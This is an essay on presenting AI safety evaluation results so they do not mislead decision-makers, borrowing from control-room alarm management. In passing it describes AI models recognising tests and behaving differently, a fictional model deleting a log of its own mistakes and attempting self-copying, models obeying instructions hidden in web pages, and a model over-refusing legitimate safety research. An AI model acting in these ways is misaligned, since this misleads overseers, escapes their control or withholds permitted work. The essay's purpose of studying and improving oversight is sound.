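# Designing AI Safety Evaluation Reports So That Their Presentation Does Not Mislead Decision-Makers

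## What safety evaluation reports are, who decides on them, and what control rooms can teach

A safety evaluation tests what harm an AI model can do or tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. The leading developers run these tests before releasing a model and publish the results in a system card, which also describes the safeguards and gives the developer's judgement of the risk. The decision-maker (the person or body that approves, restricts, delays or withdraws a deployment) has seldom run the tests. Executives and board members work from a report in which other people have chosen and labelled the results, drawn the charts and written the summary. After release, a different group watches dashboards and alarms for signs of misuse or misbehaviour.

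A safety evaluation report can mislead even when all its numbers are correct. A reader may assume a high score is good when it is bad, or miss a caveat that appears forty pages away from the claim it limits. Designers of industrial control rooms, hospital monitors and public risk information have worked on related problems for decades, and most of the evidence on how presentation changes decisions comes from those fields rather than from AI.

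### From a test run to a release decision

A hacking result for GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI released in September 2026, shows how widely a single evaluation result can spread. OpenAI's policy for severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, includes a threshold called Critical. A threshold here is a value or level that the developer sets in advance and that is meant to change a decision when it is crossed. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) explains that a model at the Critical level for cybersecurity can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses across well-protected systems.

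A test run records only what a model did under one set-up, with certain tools, prompts and numbers of attempts. A capable model can score low if testers set up the run poorly. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, acknowledged in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques such as best-of-N, in which testers keep the best of several attempts. It judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) treats the result of any one-time attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what users may later get from it.

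Some capabilities cannot be safely tested directly, such as attacking a real power grid, so OpenAI measures proxies and decides beforehand what score would suggest that a model may have crossed a threshold. A weak score on some of these tests helps rule the capability out, but a strong score does not prove that the model has it. If a test run gives only a lower bound on what the model can do, even a low score cannot rule anything out by itself. OpenAI therefore also relies on safety margins, attacks on the model by human experts, and what it calls a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

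A number reported alone leaves out most of this information. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) gives the example of an "11% hallucination rate", meaning how often a model makes things up. The reader has to guess 11% of what, for whom and under which conditions.

Whoever charts the score then chooses what to compare it with. Putting the new model's bar beside its predecessor's shows whether the new model scored higher. If the chart instead has a line at the threshold, readers can see how close the model is to a score that should change the decision. Both charts can be accurate, but a reader who sees only the first cannot tell how close the model is to the threshold.

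The wording about Astra also grew firmer as the finding spread. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that recent test results and expert assessments meant the company could not rule out critical capabilities. Eleven days later, OpenAI wrote of preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the threshold. By 3 September, Axios was reporting that OpenAI had designated Astra as reaching it. Further testing in those four weeks may have settled the matter. But OpenAI also treats a model as reaching the threshold when it cannot show that the model is below it, so a reader who sees only the designation cannot know whether testers demonstrated the capability or failed to rule it out. The difference may hardly affect the choice of safeguards, since the same ones follow either way, but it matters more to, say, a bank deciding how urgently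 to repair its old software.

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on the day it released the model. Six days later, according to the card's change log, the company expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests, which check whether the model behaves as intended, and added that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. People inside OpenAI may have already known this, but the card's first readers had a less complete account. OpenAI's shorter *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* includes a numbered finding that Astra is "significantly safer" than its predecessor in higher-risk scenarios. The finding gives the direction of the change but not its size or the remaining failure rate, and it refers readers to the full card for more.

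OpenAI released Astra in stages, starting with a limited set of organisations, and Axios reported that the strongest cybersecurity capabilities would stay with a small group of trusted testers. The same finding had already changed how OpenAI handled the model internally. The company explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that after the August determination it began to monitor all use of Astra with tools, and kept many workloads paused until they met a stricter security standard. The two decisions required different parts of the evidence, because the people guarding the research cluster needed to know what Astra could break out of, while the people planning the release needed to know what outside users could do with it.

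### Who reads the report, and what each reader can decide

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two audiences for safety evidence. One is safety engineers, who can check the technical argument. The other is executives, at the company or a regulator, who must say yes or no and may have little technical background.

At OpenAI, the engineers' work goes to an internal Safety Advisory Group. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group reviews one report on capabilities and one on safeguards, assesses the remaining risk, and advises whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, company leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees these decisions.

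Anthropic produces a system card for each new model and, every three to six months, a Risk Report covering all its public models. Its own experts draft the Risk Report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may deploy. After deciding, they send the report, the internal criticism and their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, so board members normally read about a decision that others have already made. However, the board and the Trust must approve the report themselves when it relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little to the danger other companies' models already pose.

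Regulators receive their own versions of these reports. OpenAI prepares a model report under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a transparency report under California's frontier AI law. Depending on the law, a regulator may ask for more evidence, order changes or decide whether a model can stay in operation. Many regulators lack the staff to examine the reports closely. Barrett and colleagues cite a workshop at which British regulators said they had trouble recruiting people with a background in AI. They also cite a figure that under 1% of new American AI PhDs go into government.

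External reviewers cannot stop a release, but they can disagree in public. Anthropic shows them a nearly complete text and asks them to comment within 30 days on the quality of the reasoning, on claims they dispute and on whether the company hid too much in the public version. The company commits to such a review only when the Trust requests one, or when a report both covers a model past the company's threshold for automated AI research and omits important information. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a 2026 commentary from the research organisation GovAI, welcome the Risk Reports because they include the reasoning behind a decision to proceed, but object that Anthropic still largely evaluates itself.

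Customers choose whether to adopt a model, for which tasks, and with what checks on its output. They are probably the worst served of these readers, because the published scores come from the developer's tests, not the customer's workplace. Schwartz and Waters argue that dashboards and training can help such people interpret a metric but cannot supply evidence that nobody has collected; the same limit applies to every improvement in presentation.

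### A report before release, a dashboard afterwards

A release report supports a single, deliberate decision. Its readers can reread a page, argue over it, and ask the testers to repeat a test. If they misread the report, the mistake may last until someone has a reason to revisit the decision.

People who watch a dashboard see a continuous stream of signals, most of them unimportant but a few urgent. OpenAI's monitoring of its own training runs and evaluations is a well-described example, though it begins long before release. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. Suspicious cases go to automated investigators, which are slower and cost more to run. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the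 alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity being monitored.

### What counts as an alarm

Engineers in process industries such as oil refining and chemicals would recognise that page as an alarm, which they define as a sound or visible signal that alerts an operator to a malfunction or abnormal condition requiring a timely response. The consultancy exida's *Alarm Management* explains that this definition excludes limits that only write to a log, messages meant for engineers or managers, notices that a pump has stopped as planned, and problems that can wait. The British safety regulator HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* adds that every alarm should have a defined response and leave the operator enough time to carry it out.

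Plants came to need rules about alarms when alarms became cheap to add. Before the 1990s, an alarm was typically a bulb on the control room wall, and each one had at least some justification. Computer-based control then brought thousands of "free" software alarms, which engineers often added with little thought and operators saw as scrolling lists. Major accidents followed in which poor alarm systems played a large part. This account comes from ISA's *The Evolution of Alarm Management*, whose author, Bill Hollifield, sells advice on the subject. But IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022) also notes that investigators of major incidents have often named ineffective alarm systems as a contributing factor.

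Three documents dominate alarm management. EEMUA 191 is a guide that the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association first issued in 1999. EEMUA says alarm users wrote it with input from the British regulator. The current fourth edition, *Alarm Systems*, came out in November 2024. ISA-18.2 is an American standard that the International Society of Automation published in 2009 and revised in 2016. It treats alarm management as a life cycle, from deciding to have an alarm to auditing the running system. IEC 62682 is the international version, which the International Electrotechnical Commission adapted from ISA-18.2 in 2014 and updated in 2022. Unlike a guide, the two standards contain mandatory requirements, including a review in which engineers must justify each alarm.

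### How far the comparison reaches

Some of the control room's difficulties clearly recur in AI. In both places, people have many signals to follow and limited attention. By November 2026, for example, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page listed separate cards and addenda for several members of the GPT-6 family, so a reader who wants the current evidence on one of them may have to piece it together. Disasters are also rare, so most warnings come to nothing, and people who have answered many such warnings answer the next one more slowly or less carefully. Engineers call this alarm fatigue, and it does not seem to be specific to refineries.

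There is also a precedent for moving the guidance to a new field. *Informing Healthcare Alarm Design and Use* (Pruitt, Bocknek and colleagues, 2023) collected 356 alarm guidelines from the car, aviation and nuclear industries, and a panel of clinical and human factors experts judged 327 of them relevant to healthcare. This is encouraging, but it reflects expert opinion about relevance and doesn't show whether patients fared better. The most important similarity between nurses and plant operators here is that both must react to a signal within minutes, so the precedent supports borrowing the guidance for AI monitoring teams far better than for boards.

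A system card goes to managers and sets no deadline for a response, so it does not meet the industry's definition of an alarm. Operators act within minutes on foreseen faults. They have written response procedures, and IEC's standard includes clauses on refresher training. Executives take days or weeks to act. For example, four weeks passed between OpenAI's first statement about Astra's hacking ability and the release. A rule that suits operators, such as showing only what they can take in at a glance, could harm readers who need the detail and have time for it.

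The evidence also differs in kind. Engineers reading a pressure gauge seldom disagree about what pressure is, but assessing an AI model can require more subjective judgement. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and relied on more subjective assessments than it would like. AI models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested and may behave differently as a result, which a pressure vessel cannot do. OpenAI advises readers of the Astra card to consider its alignment results alongside its findings on whether the model recognises tests.

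Plant operators feel pressure to keep production going, but the executives who approve a model have a more direct financial interest because they run the company that will sell it. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's argument that its earlier policy gave it a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or could even have required a pause. A clearer chart helps a reader who has misunderstood the evidence much more than one who would rather not find the threshold crossed. The people drafting the report usually know which answer that second reader would prefer.

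## Choosing which findings the decision-maker sees

Before drawing charts or writing a summary, the drafters of a release report choose which results the decision-maker will see. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August runs to 186 pages, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The executive summary of findings takes up about four of those pages. The section on misaligned models in high-stakes settings begins on page 17, but its limitations come on page 67 and its overall assessment of the risk on page 71. A board member with an hour to spare will probably read little beyond the summary, so a finding that the drafters leave out of it is much less likely to affect the decision.

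To solve this, the drafters have to sort the findings rather than shorten the report. Outside experts need the material to check the argument, and Mowshowitz thought almost all of it was meaningfully new. Process engineers have a written procedure for a similar sorting job, which they call rationalisation.

### How engineers justify an alarm

In alarm rationalisation, a team reviews each proposed alarm and either justifies it or drops it. The team works from an "alarm philosophy", a document in which the company has already defined what counts as an alarm and how to rank one. *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) Safety Centre, recommends a facilitator, experts from several disciplines and feedback from operators.

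Dunn and Sands (2020), who co-chair the committee behind ISA-18.2, explain in *Alarm management questions that everyone asks* that under the standard, the team documents the consequence the alarm is meant to prevent, the operator's action and the time available for it. In Rockwell Automation's *Alarm Rationalization and Implementation*, the team first checks that the alarm is valid and determines the consequence of inaction. It then records the likely cause, how an operator can confirm and correct it, and how long the operator has. The team assigns a priority and a class and sets the limit at which the alarm sounds only after completing these steps.

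Suppose someone proposes an alarm that sounds when the fuel in a tank gets too high. If nobody responds, the tank overflows. The operator can confirm the level on a second gauge and close the inlet valve. But if the tank overflows eight minutes after the alarm sounds, and closing the valve takes ten minutes, the alarm comes too late. The team then has to set the alarm to sound at a lower level or fit an automatic shut-off. If the team can't think of anything for the operator to do, the signal should be recorded in a log instead of triggering an alarm.

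exida's *Alarm Response Procedures* has a similar list of things to record, including the setpoint, the potential causes and the allowable response time. Neither exida nor Dunn and Sands list an owner for each alarm. They hardly need to, because the operator is always the one expected to act.

These reviews can change many alarms. In a made-up example, Dunn and Sands expect a company with about 4,500 alarms at each site to add or remove half of them and to change the priority or setpoint of 80%. The IChemE Safety Centre suggests checking such changes by working out how the past month or year of alarms would have looked with the changes in place.

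Alarm rationalisation can also go badly wrong. One of the two co-chairs worked at a company that had reportable incidents after a well-known contractor "rationalized critical alarms out of existence". A team that sorts safety findings could drop critical findings in the same way, and would have a stronger motive to do so.

### Asking the same questions of a test result

To adapt the procedure to evaluation findings, the drafters can ask which decision each result could change, at what value it would do so, and who would act. The last question is new to the procedure, added because a release involves several people with different powers. The chief executive can delay the launch, while a product manager may only be able to switch off a feature.

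Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) lists three kinds of decision that the company's safety tests inform: whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards ship with it, and what the next round of safety training and research should focus on. Results that matter only for future research can wait until after the release. The other results need to appear near the front of the report, but not necessarily together, since someone can decide whether to release a model separately from settling the details of a safeguard.

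If drafters pick only the results that crossed a limit, the decision-maker sees only bad news and can't tell what the case for release depends on. A reassuring result also belongs on the page if a bad result on the same test would have stopped the release.

Developers have often not said what score would change their conclusion. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a critique of published reports, gives an example from OpenAI, which wrote that several biology evaluations showed its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. According to the critique, OpenAI did not explain how it reached this conclusion or what results would change its mind. A decision-maker who reads "on the cusp" therefore can't tell how much higher the next model would have to score before OpenAI concluded that it could give novices meaningful help.

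A reasonable objection to asking for a value is that for many tests nobody can give a good one. *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, an outside summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, says that Anthropic's revised Responsible Scaling Policy puts less emphasis on thresholds that simply rule a capability in or out, and more on an overall assessment. It says this assessment involves judgement calls because the model had saturated many concrete evaluations, scoring so near the top that the results no longer distinguished a capable model from a more capable one. Inventing a number for such a test would be worse than admitting there isn't one, but the drafters can still state which claim the result supports and what kind of evidence would defeat it. This matters more under a flexible policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that the new policy rests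 on flexibility and a "strong argument", and so ultimately on trust in the company.

Evaluation teams can sort their tests by relevance before running them, just as plants decide which potential alarms to keep before anyone knows which will sound. A team that waits until the scores are in may find it easy to convince itself that an awkward result was never very relevant.

### Forty results for one release

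A fictional developer plans to release a model called Tern. Its safety team has 40 tests and agrees, before running any of them, that 5 could change the release decision, 9 could set conditions on the release, and the results of the other 26 belong in an appendix. The table gives some of the results.

| Result for Tern | Value agreed beforehand | What it could change | Who acts | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
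| Answers 61% of questions on fixing failed virus experiments | 55% or more | Release waits for tests by outside biologists | Chief executive | Decision page |
| Breaks fully into a simulated company network in 3 of 20 attempts | Any full break-in | Release goes to vetted security firms only | Chief executive | Decision page |
| Outside testers find a general way around the safeguards in 6 hours | Under 40 hours | Release waits for a repair | Chief executive | Decision page |
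| Completes 0 of 12 tasks in copying itself to another server | 4 or more | Release stops | Chief executive | Decision page |
| Appears to recognise 22% of alignment tests as tests | Over 10% | Alignment results no longer count in favour of release | Chief executive | Decision page |
| Obeys instructions hidden in web pages in 2.1% of attempts | Over 0.5% | Browsing ships switched off | Head of product | Conditions |
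| Gives unsafe answers to 4% of questions about drug doses | Over 1% | A medical filter ships with the model | Head of safeguards | Conditions |
| Answers 97% of school chemistry questions | None | Nothing | Nobody | Appendix |

Tern failed every self-copying task. Although this is good news, the result stays on the decision page because four successes would have stopped the release. The page also reports how often Tern recognised that it was being tested, because this weakens the evidence from the alignment tests, even though it is not itself a harm.

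Of the 26 results in the appendix, 14 come from tests of general skill that nobody could link to a decision, 8 come from tests on which earlier models had already scored full marks, and 4 repeat other measurements with small changes. The appendix gives each result's score and a one-line reason for putting it there, so that a reviewer can challenge the sorting without redoing it.

In one of the 14 general-skill tests, on summarising company accounts, a tester then notices that Tern deleted a log file that recorded its own mistakes. There was no agreed value for this because nobody had foreseen it. The team moves the result to the decision page, leaving 6 results there, 9 in the conditions and 25 in the appendix. Evaluations are partly a search for unforeseen behaviour, so a sorting rule for AI needs to make it easy to move results up. The fictional company lets any tester do this, but it requires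 a written reason and the agreement of someone outside the drafting team to move a result down.

The company could also check its sorting rule against history, as the chemical engineers did. It would apply the rule to the report on its previous model and see whether the findings that later caused trouble would have reached the decision page.

### What the reporting schemes require

ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by an international network of AI measurement bodies on a Canadian government site, says informed decision-making requires good reporting. Researchers have proposed several reporting schemes since 2025. Most focus on whether another expert could understand or repeat a test, and give much less guidance on what should change in response to a result.

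STREAM comes closest to covering the questions above. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed this reporting standard, published as *STREAM (ChemBio)*, with advice from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. It covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. A report that follows the standard states which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability of concern. It connects its overall conclusion to the evidence, gives conditions that would falsify that conclusion, and states whether the developer registered those conditions beforehand. It also describes any notable disagreement about what the results mean, and how much time people had to interpret them before deployment. This last item is unusual, and it is useful because a decision-maker should probably trust an interpretation less if the experts had only a weekend to produce it.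 The checklist does not require a report to name who must act on a result.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports with this standard and found that they fell short. Each report had useful details that the others lacked, but all of them were weaker on giving examples of test material and listing the conditions under which testers had tried to draw out the model's abilities.

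Audit Cards deal more with the circumstances of a test. For *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 papers and interviewed 10 experts, then scored 20 evaluation reports dated from 2023 to February 2025. They gave each report 0 to 2 points on each of nine items for how fully it covered the item, regardless of how good the underlying test was. The average was 0.86, with the highest score for limitations (1.30) and the lowest for integrity (0.15), which covers how a company chose and paid its auditors. More recent reports may do better.

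The scheme also asks for an executive summary for non-technical readers and for "obsolescence criteria", which are changes that would make a finding out of date, such as substantial further training. These criteria do link a finding to a decision, because the decision-maker can use them to judge when to reopen that decision.

Two further schemes have almost the same name. Evaluation Cards, from June 2026, is a working online system that gathers published results and flags what is missing from them. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026, *Evaluation Cards*) derived its fields by reviewing 52 papers selected from 748 candidates. They also interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists (10, according to their abstract). The system covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results.

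They found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation that the scheme covers. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one organisation had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the scheme's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. For example, one organisation reported that a Llama 3.2 model scored 20.9% on a general knowledge test, and another reported 61.8%. The collection leans towards English-language benchmarks and the most advanced models, and much of it concerns general ability, so these figures describe AI evaluation as a whole better than they describe safety testing.

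All the policy specialists whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed wanted clear takeaways, because policy readers have little time to piece together technical details. The system therefore opens in a plain-language mode, where a summary note on each benchmark always states what it measures, its main caveat and whom it is intended for. These entries would help a reader who has never heard of the benchmark. A fourth entry, stating which decision a result could change, would help a decision-maker, although a public database could include it only if developers had published that information.

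*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) describes a short form that a developer fills in for one model. The paper also reviews 68 papers and sorts the problems it found into reproducibility, accessibility and accountability. Its sample card for one version of the open model OLMo 2 has a single line for safety, with a score of 80.6 and "N.A" in the metric column. The card shows how little information there was, but a reader can't tell from it whether 80.6 is good enough for any particular use. The most useful part of the scheme for decision-makers is a procedure for challenging claims, with a named team to respond, published deadlines, and corrections or further tests when a challenge succeeds.

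### When accurate detail misleads

These schemes mostly ask developers to report more, which is usually right for expert readers. But on a page for a busy decision-maker, extra detail can do harm even when it is accurate.

In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) tested this with a deliberately unfair model. The model predicted that Black men would fail the bar exam, the test that American lawyers must pass, and that everyone else would pass. It was right 93.7% of the time, but predicting a pass for every candidate would have been right 94.8% of the time.

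The researchers recruited participants online and analysed the answers of 83 of them, in three groups. Each person judged whether each of eight candidates would pass. The first group (28 people) saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a little about where the model came from. The second group (27 people) also saw accuracy statistics. The third group (28 people) saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of similar candidates. All the added information was correct, and none of it helped anyone judge whether the model was fair.

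People who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, against 69.5% in the other two groups. Based on the published test statistic, the amount of information accounted for about 14% of the variation in agreement between people, which is a fairly large effect for a change in presentation. People who saw everything also agreed with the model's mistakes more often (89.3% against 75.3%). Their average score on a trust questionnaire was 25.3, compared with 16.8 for those who saw the least. Accuracy statistics alone did not raise trust significantly, but people who saw them rated the model as fairer on race, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale against 3.9. Ratings of gender bias, general bias and ethics did not differ significantly between the groups.

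The task was not much like reading a safety report. The participants were paid volunteers with no responsibility for the result, they judged one candidate at a time, and they had no colleagues to argue with. The experiment doesn't show whether executives who read these reports regularly would be harder to impress or just as easily reassured by a thick document. Because it added several kinds of information together, it also doesn't show whether the amount or the content made the difference.

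A short decision page is an improvement only if it includes the important finding. No group was told that the model used only race and gender, the one fact that would have exposed it. Even among those who saw the least information, only 12 of 28 noticed a problem with race or gender, and nobody in any group gave a fully correct account of how the model worked. Removing padding made people less trusting, but it didn't show them what was wrong.

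*Treating symptoms or root causes* (2026) cites earlier studies that fit with this result. People preferred explanations with more detail about how a cause works and felt that they understood more, though sometimes they didn't. Some people instead liked an option less as its explanation grew longer. Because many readers will prefer a longer report, drafters can't rely on them to ask for a shorter one.

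### Keeping the rest within reach

The obvious objection is that selection gives a company a respectable way to bury bad news. McCaslin and colleagues recall that Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. A company could do the same with a system card by moving a worrying result to an appendix and calling the move rationalisation.

An honest selection of findings can also mislead. Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 argued that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development was very low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, examined the argument using non-public material. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. A board member who had seen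 only "very low" could not have found the weakness in the argument.

Drafters can answer much of this objection with a layered report. The decision-maker gets a short page with the findings that could change the decision. Each finding links to a section with the argument and the main evidence, and that section links to the full results, including everything the drafters left off the page. The drafters publish all the layers, so a reader can trace any claim on the short page to the test that supports it.

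Anthropic's August report already has part of this structure, since it sets out its case on misalignment as numbered claims. Claim 3 is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Four narrower claims support it, but two of them are only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely" given the evidence each covers. Several moderate reasons can together justify a stronger conclusion, provided they don't share a weakness. The report's list of limitations includes the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which could affect more than one of these claims. A reader can find this problem in the lower layers of the report, but someone who stops at "very unlikely" will miss it. A caveat that could weaken several claims at once should therefore be on the top page.

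The links have to lead to the exact result. Reuel and colleagues describe every score using up to five levels, from a family of related benchmarks down to the metric. GPT-5's score of 0.994 on "MATH", for example, is its accuracy on the advanced part of a benchmark called MATH-500, as reported by the firm Artificial Analysis. Without those details, someone checking the claim might find a different MATH score and conclude that one of the two was wrong. In its advice on third-party evaluations, OpenAI also recommends labelling comparisons between systems that each ran under their own best set-up, so that readers don't assume the systems had the same tools and budget.

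A little experimental evidence supports grouping less important material instead of deleting it. *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (2026) compared two ways of handling irrelevant details in explanations produced by a logic program. Removing the details reduced the mental effort of reading, while clustering them under a more general description improved understanding. On Tern's decision page, clustering might mean a line stating that 25 further results could not have changed the release, with the reasons and a link. The experiment used formal logic puzzles, not safety evidence, so it justifies little more than trying this approach.

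Developers cannot always publish everything. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The company has started to give a team from METR access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. McCaslin and colleagues recommend something similar on a smaller scale, in which the developer leaves sensitive details out of the public report, gives them to an independent body and prints that body's statement in the report. The public must then rely on the word of someone who has seen the evidence, which is weaker than seeing it themselves but much better than an unexplained gap. The need to keep details from the public is a poor reason to withhold them from the people inside the company who must approve the release.

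A layered report also needs a way to get later changes in the appendix to the decision-maker, who is unlikely to notice if a tester corrects a number after the release or an outsider successfully challenges one. The drafters can again use the column for who acts, this time to see whom to contact when a result moves past the value that would have changed the decision.

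## Showing whether a high number is good or bad

Readers of the decision page need to know whether each number is good or bad. On the page for Tern, the fictional model, 61% on one test was bad, 0 out of 12 on another was good, and 6 hours was far too short. Tern's testers would already know this, but a board member who has never seen the tests knows it only if someone has written it down.

Metric polarity is whether a higher value of a measure is good or bad. Accuracy on a medical exam has positive polarity, because more right answers are better. The share of attacks that get past a safeguard has negative polarity. Many safety measures come in pairs that add up to 100%, and drafters can report either number. For example, if 3% of a model's answers are unsafe, 97% are safe. A reader who mistakes one measure for the other will draw the opposite conclusion about the model's safety.

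### Measures with no fixed good direction

Some measures are hard to label because whether a high number is good depends on the decision. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a large jump in hacking skill. The model could find and exploit previously unknown weaknesses in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. Anthropic reasoned that this would help attackers as well as defenders, so it gave the model only to a small number of partners for defensive work. A higher score on a hacking test means the model is more useful to those partners, but it also gives whoever decides on a general release a reason to wait.

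For such a score, drafters can write what a higher value means for the decision, such as "higher means closer to the level at which we stop the release", because neither "higher is better" nor "lower is better" is right. The column of agreed values in Tern's table serves the same purpose.

A refusal rate can be too high or too low, so the number alone doesn't show whether a model behaved well. Suppose a model refuses 30% of the requests in a test. It may have refused all the harmful requests and nothing else, or it may have refused mostly benign requests and helped with many harmful ones. Testers can fix this by reporting results for harmful and benign requests separately, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 5. The model gave mostly harmless responses to harmful requests and seldom refused benign ones. A higher rate is better on the first measure and worse on the second.

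OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the cybersecurity safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model in July, block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than earlier safeguards did. OpenAI acknowledged that this can interfere with honest users' work, and it lets them retry a request on a less capable model. Readers can't tell from this number whether the increase in blocking means much better protection, many more interrupted security engineers, or some of each.

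For a few measures, the best value is zero. Anthropic often uses Claude to grade transcripts of other models' behaviour, so it tests whether Claude is more lenient when told that the work came from Claude. A positive result means favouritism and a negative one means undue harshness. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the largest bias among the models compared was 0.4 points on a ten-point scale, for Opus 4.7 in one version of the test. Averaging such results across versions of the test can hide a problem. A grader that is 2 points too lenient in one version and 2 points too harsh in another has an average bias of zero, so it looks fair. Its average distance from zero is 2 points, and reporting that figure would reveal the bias.

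Scores on tests of factual knowledge can also be hard to interpret when a model may answer "I don't know". Anthropic grades each answer as correct, incorrect or uncertain, then subtracts the percentage incorrect from the percentage correct to get a net score. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of Mythos Preview's system card, reports that the model got 60.1% of a set of hard questions right and was unsure about 12.9%. That leaves 27.0% wrong and a net score of 33.1, which looks like a poor exam mark but was the best of the models compared.

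Which model ranks best also depends on the measure. Opus 4.8 had the lowest share of incorrect answers on all four factual tests in its card, mainly because it declined to answer when it was unsure. Mythos Preview had the highest net score on all four because it gave more correct answers. Someone choosing a model to look up drug interactions may care most about avoiding wrong answers, while a quiz writer would probably prefer the higher net score. A high share of uncertain answers is neither good nor bad by itself, since an uncertain answer is better than a wrong one and worse than a right one.

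### The captions in the Mythos Preview card

Even when a high score on a measure is clearly good or clearly bad, drafters can label it the wrong way round. At least two figures in the Mythos Preview card appear to contain this mistake.

One figure covers questions with false premises. Testers asked Claude about things that don't exist, such as made-up theories, both directly (whether the thing exists) and indirectly (for example, how people usually apply it). Anthropic called it dishonest when a model rejected the idea if asked directly but answered the indirect question as if the thing were real. The figure, captioned "dishonesty rate", has bars of 80.0% for Mythos Preview, 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A reader who went by the caption would conclude that Anthropic's newest model, Mythos Preview, was its most dishonest. But just below the figure, Anthropic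 wrote that Mythos Preview was the most consistent model and the most likely to push back on false premises.

Two pages later, another figure has the same problem. Testers gave the models 500 prompts that called for tools they didn't have, such as a database, and 500 that relied on missing material, such as an attachment. Anthropic captioned the results "hallucination rate", and the bars for Mythos Preview were 84.8% for missing tools and 93.8% for missing material. Yet Anthropic wrote in the text that Mythos Preview had the lowest hallucination rate in both settings. It also warned that the rate for Opus 4.6 was elevated because the testers had picked prompts on which that model tended to hallucinate, but the bar for Opus 4.6 on missing tools was 26.0%, less than a third as high as the bar for Mythos Preview.

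A reader who noticed both figures suspected mislabelled charts rather than a dishonest model, and was almost certainly right. If the bars show honest answers and avoided hallucinations, they match everything Anthropic wrote about them. The mistake is understandable because Anthropic had defined the bad behaviour in the text, and someone then named the chart after it.

The reader could only discover this by comparing the captions with the text. Many people who use a system card look at the charts and go no further. The card also mattered more than most because few people could try the model for themselves. As *Claude Mythos Preview*, another outside summary, points out, it made up an unusually large share of what the public knew about the model.

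The direction of a good result changes repeatedly in this part of the card:

| Page | Measure, as captioned or described | Best value | Does the caption give the direction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 | Adherence to Claude's constitution, from −3 to +3 | Highest | Yes |
| 94–96 | Net score on factual questions | Highest | No |
| 97 | Dishonesty rate on false premises | Lowest, going by the caption | No |
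| 97 | Honesty rate under pressure | Highest | No |
| 99 | Hallucination rate | Lowest, going by the caption | No |
| 100 | Refusal rate on AI safety research | Lowest, in general | Yes |
| 101 | Favouritism towards Claude | Zero | Yes |
| 102 | Maths scores after training on original and on reworded reasoning | Two equal scores | No |

The last figure comes from a check for hidden messages in the model's reasoning. If rewording the reasoning had destroyed useful information, the model trained on the reworded version would have scored lower, so equal bars are reassuring.

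Both disputed captions are among those that don't indicate whether higher or lower is better. A drafter who had to add "lower is better" under a chart where the best model had the tallest bar would have had a good chance of noticing the mistake.

The refusal figure does show whether a higher score is better, but Anthropic's text could still confuse a hurried reader. Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview "scores 18%" on the test, up from 12% for Opus 4.6. The increase means that the newer model refused more requests for help with legitimate safety research, but the wording makes it sound like progress. Most of these refusals were partial, and the model offered to do the parts it considered safe.

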